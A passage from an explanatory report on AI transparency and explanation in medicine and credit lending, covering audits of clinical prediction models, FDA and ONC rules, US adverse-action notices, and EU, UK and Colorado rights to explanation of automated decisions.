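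Zech and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the network. Some were in the corners, where technicians place a metal marker to distinguish left from right. These markers look different between hospitals, so the maps suggested how the network recognized hospitals, but it was the test in Indiana that showed the reported accuracy would not carry over.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found an extreme version of the same problem. Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a network could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections. Networks trained this way had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but about 0.7 on images from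 elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues then explained individual predictions in two ways. They computed attribution maps, and they created counterfactual explanations by using a second network to alter an image until the classifier changed its answer. Both methods highlighted text markers, image borders and the patient's position. When the researchers swapped markers between images, the predictions changed, which confirmed that the markers influenced the classifier.

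The fall in AUC was enough to show that the network was unreliable, but not that collecting more images from the same two sources would be useless, which the explanations made clear. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a shortcut may also work at the next hospital, and testing there would not reveal it. If two hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognizes portable scanners will perform well at both. This is a good reason to inspect a model as well as test it, provided the explanation reflects what the network does.

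In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 papers on models for chest X-rays and CT scans and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Unlike the pneumonia and X-ray models, which had learned misleading patterns from their data, this model had learned the task its developers set. They had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

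The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If the hospital had enrolled people according to illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

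Inspecting the model would probably not have exposed this. Race was not an input. Past diagnoses, treatment and spending are reasonable predictors of future spending, and the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A feature attribution for an individual patient would have listed sensible factors. The error was in choosing cost as the label, and the researchers measured its effect by comparing the scores with patients' health.

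They did need to know one fact about how the model was made, that it was trained to predict cost. A hospital that knew this could have asked whether cost reflects illness equally well for all its patients. In this respect, the case supports transparency.

The developer reproduced the result on a national set of about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to train the model on a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, and told the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show the results were not discriminatory.

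### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals that buy a proprietary model may not be able to inspect it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had published a large independent evaluation.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

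The practical results were worse than the AUC suggests. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. An alert is most valuable when doctors have failed to treat sepsis promptly, and the model caught 183 such patients, or 7% of those with sepsis.

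Wong and colleagues audited only outcomes, so they needed the model's scores and the patients' records but not its formula. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), explains part of the problem. It examined 77,582 further hospital stays at Michigan and found that the model did about as well as a coin toss when only scores from before doctors had recognized the illness were counted. Kamran and colleagues suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicions, because a doctor who fears sepsis orders tests and treatment, which enter the record. A doctor who saw a list of the inputs might have guessed this, but only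 the outcome data could show how little of the model's accuracy remained without those suspicions.

### Audits and tests since 2025

Researchers have also started to test models on invented patients. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, gave models made-up cases with dangerously abnormal measurements. Models that predict death in hospital failed to recognize about two-thirds of them. Like the doctors' objection to the asthma rule, this kind of test compares the model with medical knowledge instead of with more records from the same source. It also works on a black box. But somebody has to think of the right cases, and the 1990s researchers were worried about the patterns they had not thought of.

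An accuracy audit can mislead a hospital even after the model is in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this mathematically. Suppose a model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die soon, and doctors therefore spare them radiotherapy. If radiotherapy would have helped these patients most, they now die sooner than before, which makes the model's predictions look highly accurate. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model. This is a stricter audit than the one Wong and colleagues did, and few models have undergone it.

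The most recent evidence from government records comes from WISeR, a six-state pilot in which Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses AI vendors to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in the first three months Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and did not announce this.

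In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which brought the total to 84%. The figures alone are not enough to tell why the AI did not approve those requests. It may have applied a bad rule, or the reviewers may have had documents that it lacked. It is important to find out because vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests.

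### What clinicians, patients and regulators need to know

To decide whether to act on a patient's risk score, a doctor needs to know what the score predicts and under what conditions. A pneumonia score that assumes the usual care is of little use for judging the risk to a patient who is about to be sent home. The doctor also needs to know which facts went into the score, to notice if one is wrong or if something important is missing, such as a symptom the patient has just mentioned. Doctors who know all this can check the score, but they might still not do so, since clinicians in some experiments followed faulty models even when they saw explanations.

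Patients have a stronger interest in knowing that a model influenced a decision, what the alternatives are and how to get an error corrected than in seeing the model's formula, which they rarely need. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that existing American law on informed consent generally does not require doctors to tell patients that they used such a system. Some states have acted on this, including Texas, which passed a law in 2025 requiring health providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care. Disclosure lets patients ask questions, but this helps only if the doctor knows enough to answer. Patients in the cost-score study could not have meaningfully consented to the score's bias, because the hospital itself did not know about it.

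If a model contributes to an injury, the doctor is the easiest person to hold responsible. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that American malpractice law judges doctors mainly by whether they followed the standard of care. A doctor who rejects an unusual but correct recommendation and gives standard treatment is fairly safe, while one who accepts an unusual and wrong recommendation may be liable. This encourages doctors to use a model only to confirm what they would have done anyway. It also puts the burden on doctors, who cannot see why the model gave its answer and did not choose its training data. The vendor knows both, and the hospital chose to buy the model and set its alert threshold.

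Regulators need evidence that no single doctor or patient can collect. The racial gap in the cost score appeared only in data from thousands of people, and the sepsis model's misses became visible only after someone linked its scores to patients' outcomes. A regulator therefore has to know what a model was trained to predict and on which population, and be able to get results for different groups and hospitals. The US federal government has tried to secure some of this information through two sets of rules.

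### The FDA's test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, on four conditions. First, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. Second, it must work with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record. Third, it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Fourth, according to the statute as quoted by the American law firm Hooper Lundy, it must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

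The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published a revised version of this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, intended users and patient population, and listing the medical information it requires. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should present the relevant information and point out what is known and unknown, so that the professional can apply their own judgement.

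These recommendations do not require an interpretable model. A company could clearly describe how it trained and validated a neural network even if nobody knew why a particular patient had received a high score. The request for patient-specific information comes closer to requiring an explanation of each case, and a company using a model like the GA2M could easily meet it by listing how much each term contributed to the patient's score.

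The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. It used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review anything. Covington sees little change in the overall approach and notes that the agency still has not said which decisions count as time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also look at how automated the software is. A sepsis alert would be a likely candidate for regulation, because hours count. However, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software solely because it gives one recommendation instead of a list, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets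 the other conditions.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) makes clear that software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption, which rules out the X-ray models above. The pneumonia GA2M might well qualify. Software that a doctor can review is exempt from the FDA's own review, so the doctor becomes the main safeguard. A doctor could have caught the asthma rule, because any doctor who saw the curve would have objected, but no doctor could have seen the cost score's fault in one patient's explanation.

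### Disclosure rules for health records

The second set of rules applies to electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software used for these records. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. A disclosure rule for certified software therefore affects nearly every hospital in the country.

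ONC introduced such a rule, HTI-1, in 2024. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, and its known risks, training data, performance, and maintenance plan. People in the industry call the resulting document a model card and compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

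ONC has now abolished these requirements. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, with one revision removing the model card entirely. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the risk-management requirements. The rule was published on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

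The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also regards algorithm safety as a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the proposal had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness.

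A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, and the failures above support their view. A doctor on a night shift could do little with the fact that a score predicts cost, but a purchasing committee could have refused to use the score to choose the sickest patients. The cards had limits, since the developer wrote them. A 2019 card for the sepsis model could have repeated Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and it would have taken a study like that of Wong and colleagues to find the AUC of 0.63. Even so, the hospital would have had a written figure to compare with its own results.

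The remaining rules leave gaps. Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review, so, as Nonalgorithmic points out, only the discrimination rule covers them. The version the health department adopted in 2024 forbids discrimination through decision-support tools and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age. The cost score did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched its software for such inputs would have missed it, although the ban on discrimination would still have applied to the result.

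A hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to require them in its purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. The hospital will also have to monitor the model, because no federal certification rule will require the developer to do so. Large academic hospitals such as Michigan's have researchers who can do this work, but a small hospital that buys the same model may not.

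## What reasons does a lender owe a rejected applicant?

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, even if nobody understands the model. European law imposed a similar duty much later, through rules on personal data, and Europe's highest court has described in some detail what an explanation must contain. Lenders in both systems can still choose, to some extent, which of several true reasons to put first. In Britain, most rejected applicants are not entitled to reasons.

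### Specific, principal and accurate

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a statement of reasons or tell them that they can ask for one. A refusal is one kind of "adverse action", so lenders call the statement an adverse action notice. According to a federal document on Justia (2024), the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Sargeant argues in *Mind the Gap* that this duty also deters discrimination, because lenders will be less willing to refuse people for a forbidden reason if they know they must explain the refusal.

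Under Regulation B, a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or policies, or tell applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented lender, which refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 20%, would break this rule if it told its applicant only "Your risk score was too high", even though that is true. It has to name the facts behind the score, such as high credit utilisation or a missed payment.

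The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). In effect, this makes an explanation's fidelity to the model a legal requirement. If a lender uses a surrogate model to explain its boosted trees, and the surrogate relies on income where the trees relied on missed payments, a notice that cites income is unlawful even if it sounds sensible.

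The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, officially interprets the regulation in its *Comment for 1002.9*. Under that interpretation, a lender may describe a refusal in any words it likes, and it owes no notice to someone who expressly withdraws an application. But the duty to give notice can arise in an informal conversation. If a lender tells someone that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record, the CFPB counts that as denying an application.

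Many lenders buy a credit score from an outside company and combine it with other information. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives applicants some rights concerning that score, but the CFPB says that listing the key factors behind it does not satisfy ECOA. If a lender rejects someone partly for a low credit score and partly for changing jobs three times in a year, a list of the factors behind the score would leave the applicant unaware of the second reason.

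If a report from an outside company contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, so the applicant knows where to look for a mistake. The same article reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A notice that cites a short rental history could therefore be specific and accurate, but the applicant could not tell from it whether the lender's use of that history was unfair.

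A lender can meet its duty to give reasons by citing high credit utilisation. It does not have to publish its formula or tell the applicant that 60% would have been low enough.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Lenders that adopted machine learning had to work out how these rules applied to models they could not understand. The CFPB answered in two circulars, documents that set out how it interprets existing law.

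The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Exempting such lenders would have rewarded them for choosing models they did not understand, since a lender using 500 boosted trees would have avoided a duty that still applied to one using a readable formula.

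The second circular, from September 2023, dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal as checkboxes. A lender may not tick the closest reason if the real one is different or more specific. The text, reproduced by the Compliance Alliance, gives an example from Regulation B. A lender that looks only at references from banks should tell a rejected applicant that their bank references were insufficient, because the form's "Insufficient credit references" would be too broad.

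This matters more for machine-learning models because they often use data that the checklist does not cover. If a lender refuses an applicant mainly because a model counted how often their bank balance fell below $100, a box about credit references does not describe the reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The statutory duty remained, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The circulars had only interpreted that duty, so withdrawing them did not create an exception for complex models. Lenders lost an official statement of how the agency read the law, and they may reasonably have concluded that it would pursue such cases less actively. But a court can still interpret the statute and the regulation the same way. The circular's example about bank references came from Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not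 affect it.

### Which reason comes first

A lender that has to give its principal reasons must rank them, and for that it needs something to compare the applicant with. The ranking can depend heavily on this choice, as the invented lender's formula shows. The refused applicant has 80% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 40,000. The lender could compare this applicant with the average applicant, who we will suppose has 30% utilisation, no missed payments and an income of 50,000, for an estimated risk of 3.7%. It could also use an approved applicant with 70% utilisation, no missed payments and an income of 50,000, for an estimated risk of 9.5%.

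The table shows how much each feature adds to the refused applicant's log-odds of default (its weight times the difference between the two people).

| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 2.35 | 1.35 |

In the first comparison, high utilisation is the main reason for the refusal. In the second, the main reason is the missed payment, and utilisation barely ranks above income. Both columns are correct, and each adds up exactly to the difference between the two people's scores. They differ because the first explains why this person is riskier than most applicants, while the second explains why the lender refused this person but approved someone fairly similar. Opacity is not the cause, since the model has only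 four numbers and the lender knows everything about it.

The reason a lender gives affects what the applicant does next. Someone told that utilisation was the main problem will probably pay down a card, while someone told that it was a missed payment will probably check their record and may discover that the payment was somebody else's. The reason can also mislead. If the applicant cut utilisation to 70%, like the approved applicant, their risk would still be 24.0%. If their income also rose to 50,000, it would be 20.6%, and the lender would refuse them again. Cutting utilisation to 30% would bring the risk down to 10.4% and get them the loan, despite the missed payment.

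With three features, the lender can avoid most of the problem by listing both main reasons. But if a model has hundreds of features, a useful notice has room for only a few, so the comparison determines which ones the applicant hears about. How the lender divides up its data also affects which reasons come first. If it replaced utilisation with three overlapping measures of debt that split the 1.25 equally, each would contribute about 0.42. The missed payment would then come first even in the comparison with the average applicant, although debt would matter as much as before.

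Lenders who use post-hoc methods to explain black-box models have further choices to make. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same method can explain a refusal in materially different ways depending on the reference data. A lender could exploit this by choosing settings that put the responsibility on borrowers, or that make a proxy for a protected characteristic look unimportant. Even an honest lender has to choose some settings, and applicants rarely see which ones.

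Bauer and colleagues propose that regulators accredit independent intermediaries to produce explanations in a standard form, with their methods open to audit. Standardization would stop lenders from picking a convenient comparison for each case. Someone would still have to choose the standard comparison, and the invented lender's example suggests that this choice depends partly on the notice's purpose. If the purpose is to help people get approved next time, a comparison with approved applicants seems more useful than one with the average.

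### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Union has no general equivalent of the American notice. Its first rules on explaining automated refusals came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

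Researchers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the following year that it gave people only a more limited right to be informed. The wording of the regulation supported their reading. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the right to an explanation of a decision is mentioned explicitly only in recital 71. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties themselves.

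On the narrow reading, the invented lender would only have to tell all its applicants that it uses utilisation, payment history and income to predict default. On the broad reading, it would also owe the refused applicant an explanation of the decision in their own case.

Some national courts preferred something close to the narrow reading. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the aggregate weights of the factors it used, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Aggregate weights are a global explanation, which can mislead someone who wants to know about a single decision. In Górski's example, income has half the weight in the model overall, but one applicant is rejected because of their credit history.

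The word "solely" also caused a problem. In much of Europe, one company calculates a credit score and another decides whether to lend. The scoring company could claim that it had decided nothing, while the lender could claim that its staff made the decision and that it did not know how the score was calculated. The applicant would then get no explanation from either.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains that the applicant can then demand information about the logic involved. A lender with a fixed 20% limit plainly draws strongly on its score. The answer is less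 clear for a bank whose loan officers weigh the score against an interview and a business plan.

The SCHUFA judgment decided who has to give information, but not how much. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had recommended that people receive both a sufficiently detailed explanation of the method and the reasons for their own result. His opinion did not bind the Court, which addressed the question just over a year after the SCHUFA judgment.

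### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which cited trade secrets and would not explain the result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR, but another court, which had to enforce that ruling, was unsure exactly what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the customer had meanwhile obtained a score showing very good credit standing, which made the original refusal harder to understand.

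The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used, and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

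A suitable explanation from the invented lender might be: "We used three facts about you: 80% credit utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 40,000. The first two raised your estimated risk and your income lowered it. We would have approved the loan if your utilisation had been 60% or less and everything else had been the same." This explanation is short and specific to the applicant, who can check each fact in it.

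The last sentence of that explanation is a counterfactual. Bauer, Gill and colleagues think the Court had this kind of explanation in mind. But the Court only suggested it, and a counterfactual alone might not meet the Court's main requirement. An applicant told only that 60% utilisation would have been enough would not learn that the lender had also counted a missed payment, and so could not discover that the missed payment was someone else's.

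The Court also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. Even the invented lender's four-number formula would be insufficient for most people, who have never heard of log-odds. An applicant who received all the leaf values of the boosted trees would find the model transparent but not understandable.

The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot exclude the customer's right to an explanation as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

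This protects customers better than Austrian law had, but the procedure is slow and expensive for a dispute over €10 a month. Courts would struggle to do this balancing for every refused loan, which is one reason Bauer and colleagues want intermediaries to do more of it. In practice, most applicants will depend on companies giving adequate explanations voluntarily.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, emphasizes that the Court recognized a "genuine right to an explanation" and tied it to the right to contest a decision. An explanation therefore has to be detailed enough for the person to contest the decision. Sargeant writes that the judgment largely ended the debate about whether the GDPR gives people a right to understand automated decisions, and on this point Goodman and Flaxman turned out to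 be closer to the law than their critics. The judgment did not end the debate about decisions made partly by people and partly by models.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

A newer law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, covers more of those shared decisions. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), if a lender's assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

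Górski notes that this is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. It is enough that automated processing played some part in the decision, and the applicant no longer has to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on a score. A lender therefore still owes applicants an explanation when a loan officer reviews its model's output.

The content of the explanation is less certain. According to Górski, a lender might explain the "logic" by telling the applicant only that it used an AI system, listing the data that went into the system, describing how the data affect results in general or in this case, or supplying the complete formula. The GDPR uses similar language, so courts will probably look to C-203/22 for guidance. Disclosing only the use of AI or only the formula would then be inadequate.

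Górski's own proposal is that a bank should justify a rejection as well as explain how the model produced it. A judge cannot justify a verdict just by reporting what an expert witness decided, and Górski argues that a bank should not be able to justify a rejection just by citing a score. It should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the applicant can follow.

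The directive partly supports this proposal. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate for the credit in question. A lender that counts utilisation should therefore be able to say why it is relevant to a loan of this size. But Article 18(8) grants a right to an explanation of the assessment without expressly requiring the lender to defend its choice of factors to each applicant. Górski's reading is more convincing as an account of what applicants need than of what the text already guarantees.

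### Has Article 86 of the AI Act started to apply?

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a third right to explanation in Article 86. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

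The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and systems in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

Article 86 was not postponed and, on the face of the text, has applied since August 2026. The amended start dates, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces in full, keep 2 August 2026 as the general rule and list the exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, and the amending regulation leaves the article's wording unchanged.

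Two other provisions make it doubtful that applicants can use it yet. One is Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk. Most of Article 6 has been postponed because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to cover before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

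The other provision, Article 111(2), is a more serious obstacle. It covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, which include every credit model in use today. The Act as a whole applies to the companies that supply or use these systems only if the systems' designs change significantly after the rules start. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts private lenders from Article 86 until at least 2 December 2027, and for longer if they keep the same model.

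The wording of Article 111(2) has no exception for explanations, so until a court decides otherwise, an applicant would do better to rely on the other two rights. One argument against such a literal reading is that the EU attributed the postponement mainly to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that assess whether systems comply, and a lender needs neither to tell an applicant how it used a model.

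### Does Article 86 cover credit scoring at all?

Even when Article 86 fully applies, it may add little for borrowers, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. The three rights overlap but differ in when they apply and what they offer.

| Law | When the right applies | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated, or the lender draws strongly on an automated score | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences |
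| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing is involved in assessing a consumer | An explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender bases a decision on a high-risk system, with serious effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the directive already gives consumers an explanation. BEUC similarly holds that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to explanation does. However, a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, gives credit scoring as an example of where Article 86 will help. The manual predates the 2026 amendment, but the disputed paragraph did not change.

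The phrase "only to the extent" means that if another law provides part of what Article 86 offers, Article 86 can still provide the rest. A consumer who has received a full explanation under the directive would probably gain nothing more from Article 86, since any good account of the assessment and its effect on the decision would include the model's role and the main reasons. Górski is therefore likely to be right in practice about ordinary consumer loans.

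Other borrowers may still need Article 86. Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a business loan, and a loan officer considers a model's score along with the plumber's accounts and order book. The directive protects people who borrow as consumers, so it would not cover this loan. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not cover it either, if the officer did not draw strongly on the score. AlgoSoc identifies partly automated decisions like this one as the gap that Article 86 can fill. The plumber could then ask what role the model played in the decision, without having to prove that it determined the result.

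### Britain and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaces Article 22 with rules that let companies make solely automated decisions by default. The strictest limits apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, and an ordinary loan application contains little of this.

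A British lender that makes a significant automated decision must still inform the applicant and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sargeant objects that people may receive only general information when they need a personal explanation to use these safeguards. For example, an applicant who isn't told that a missed payment was considered can hardly contest it. The safeguards also apply only when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and Sargeant fears that some lenders will add a token human check to avoid them.

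Sargeant proposes a right to reasons for any refusal of credit, whoever or whatever made the decision, modelled on the American notice. This has a practical advantage over the European approach, because applicants would not have to know how the lender reached its decision before finding out whether they were entitled to an explanation.

A Colorado law, SB 26-189, will add to the American notice when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI contributes to the denial of a loan or a new account, the bank must show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

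This approach avoids the problem of ranking. If the invented lender compared its refused applicant with the average and listed only the top reason, it would mention utilisation and omit the missed payment. Under Colorado's law, the applicant would still see the missed payment and could have it corrected if it belonged to someone else. The law is less helpful when a model uses hundreds of facts, because a customer who receives all of them may not know which to check. The federal notice can help by naming the principal reasons. Lenders in Colorado will have to give customers both.

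## What makes a model transparent?

Computer scientists usually call a model "transparent" when its form lets people follow it. Lawyers and campaigners usually use the word to mean that an institution discloses facts about a model, its data and its use. The invented lender's four-number formula is transparent in the first sense even if the lender keeps it secret. If the lender published every test and leaf of its 500 boosted trees, it would disclose the whole model, but nobody could follow it.

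The term "transparency" is also ambiguous. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people who deal with it. Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be opaque to a borrower but clear to the bank's analyst.

### Lipton's three levels

Lipton looks for transparency of form in the whole model, in its parts, and in the procedure that trained it.

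A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and numbers and work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time, though Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. The loan formula easily qualifies because it needs only three multiplications and a little more arithmetic. A linear model with 500 features has the same form but contains 501 numbers. Scoring one applicant by hand would take about 83 minutes at ten seconds per multiplication, and the person doing it could not hold the whole model in mind.

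The small neural network described earlier, with three features and 100 hidden units, also contains 501 numbers and takes about as many steps to work through. With ten hidden units, it would contain only 51 numbers, so a person could simulate it much more easily than the large linear model. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable.

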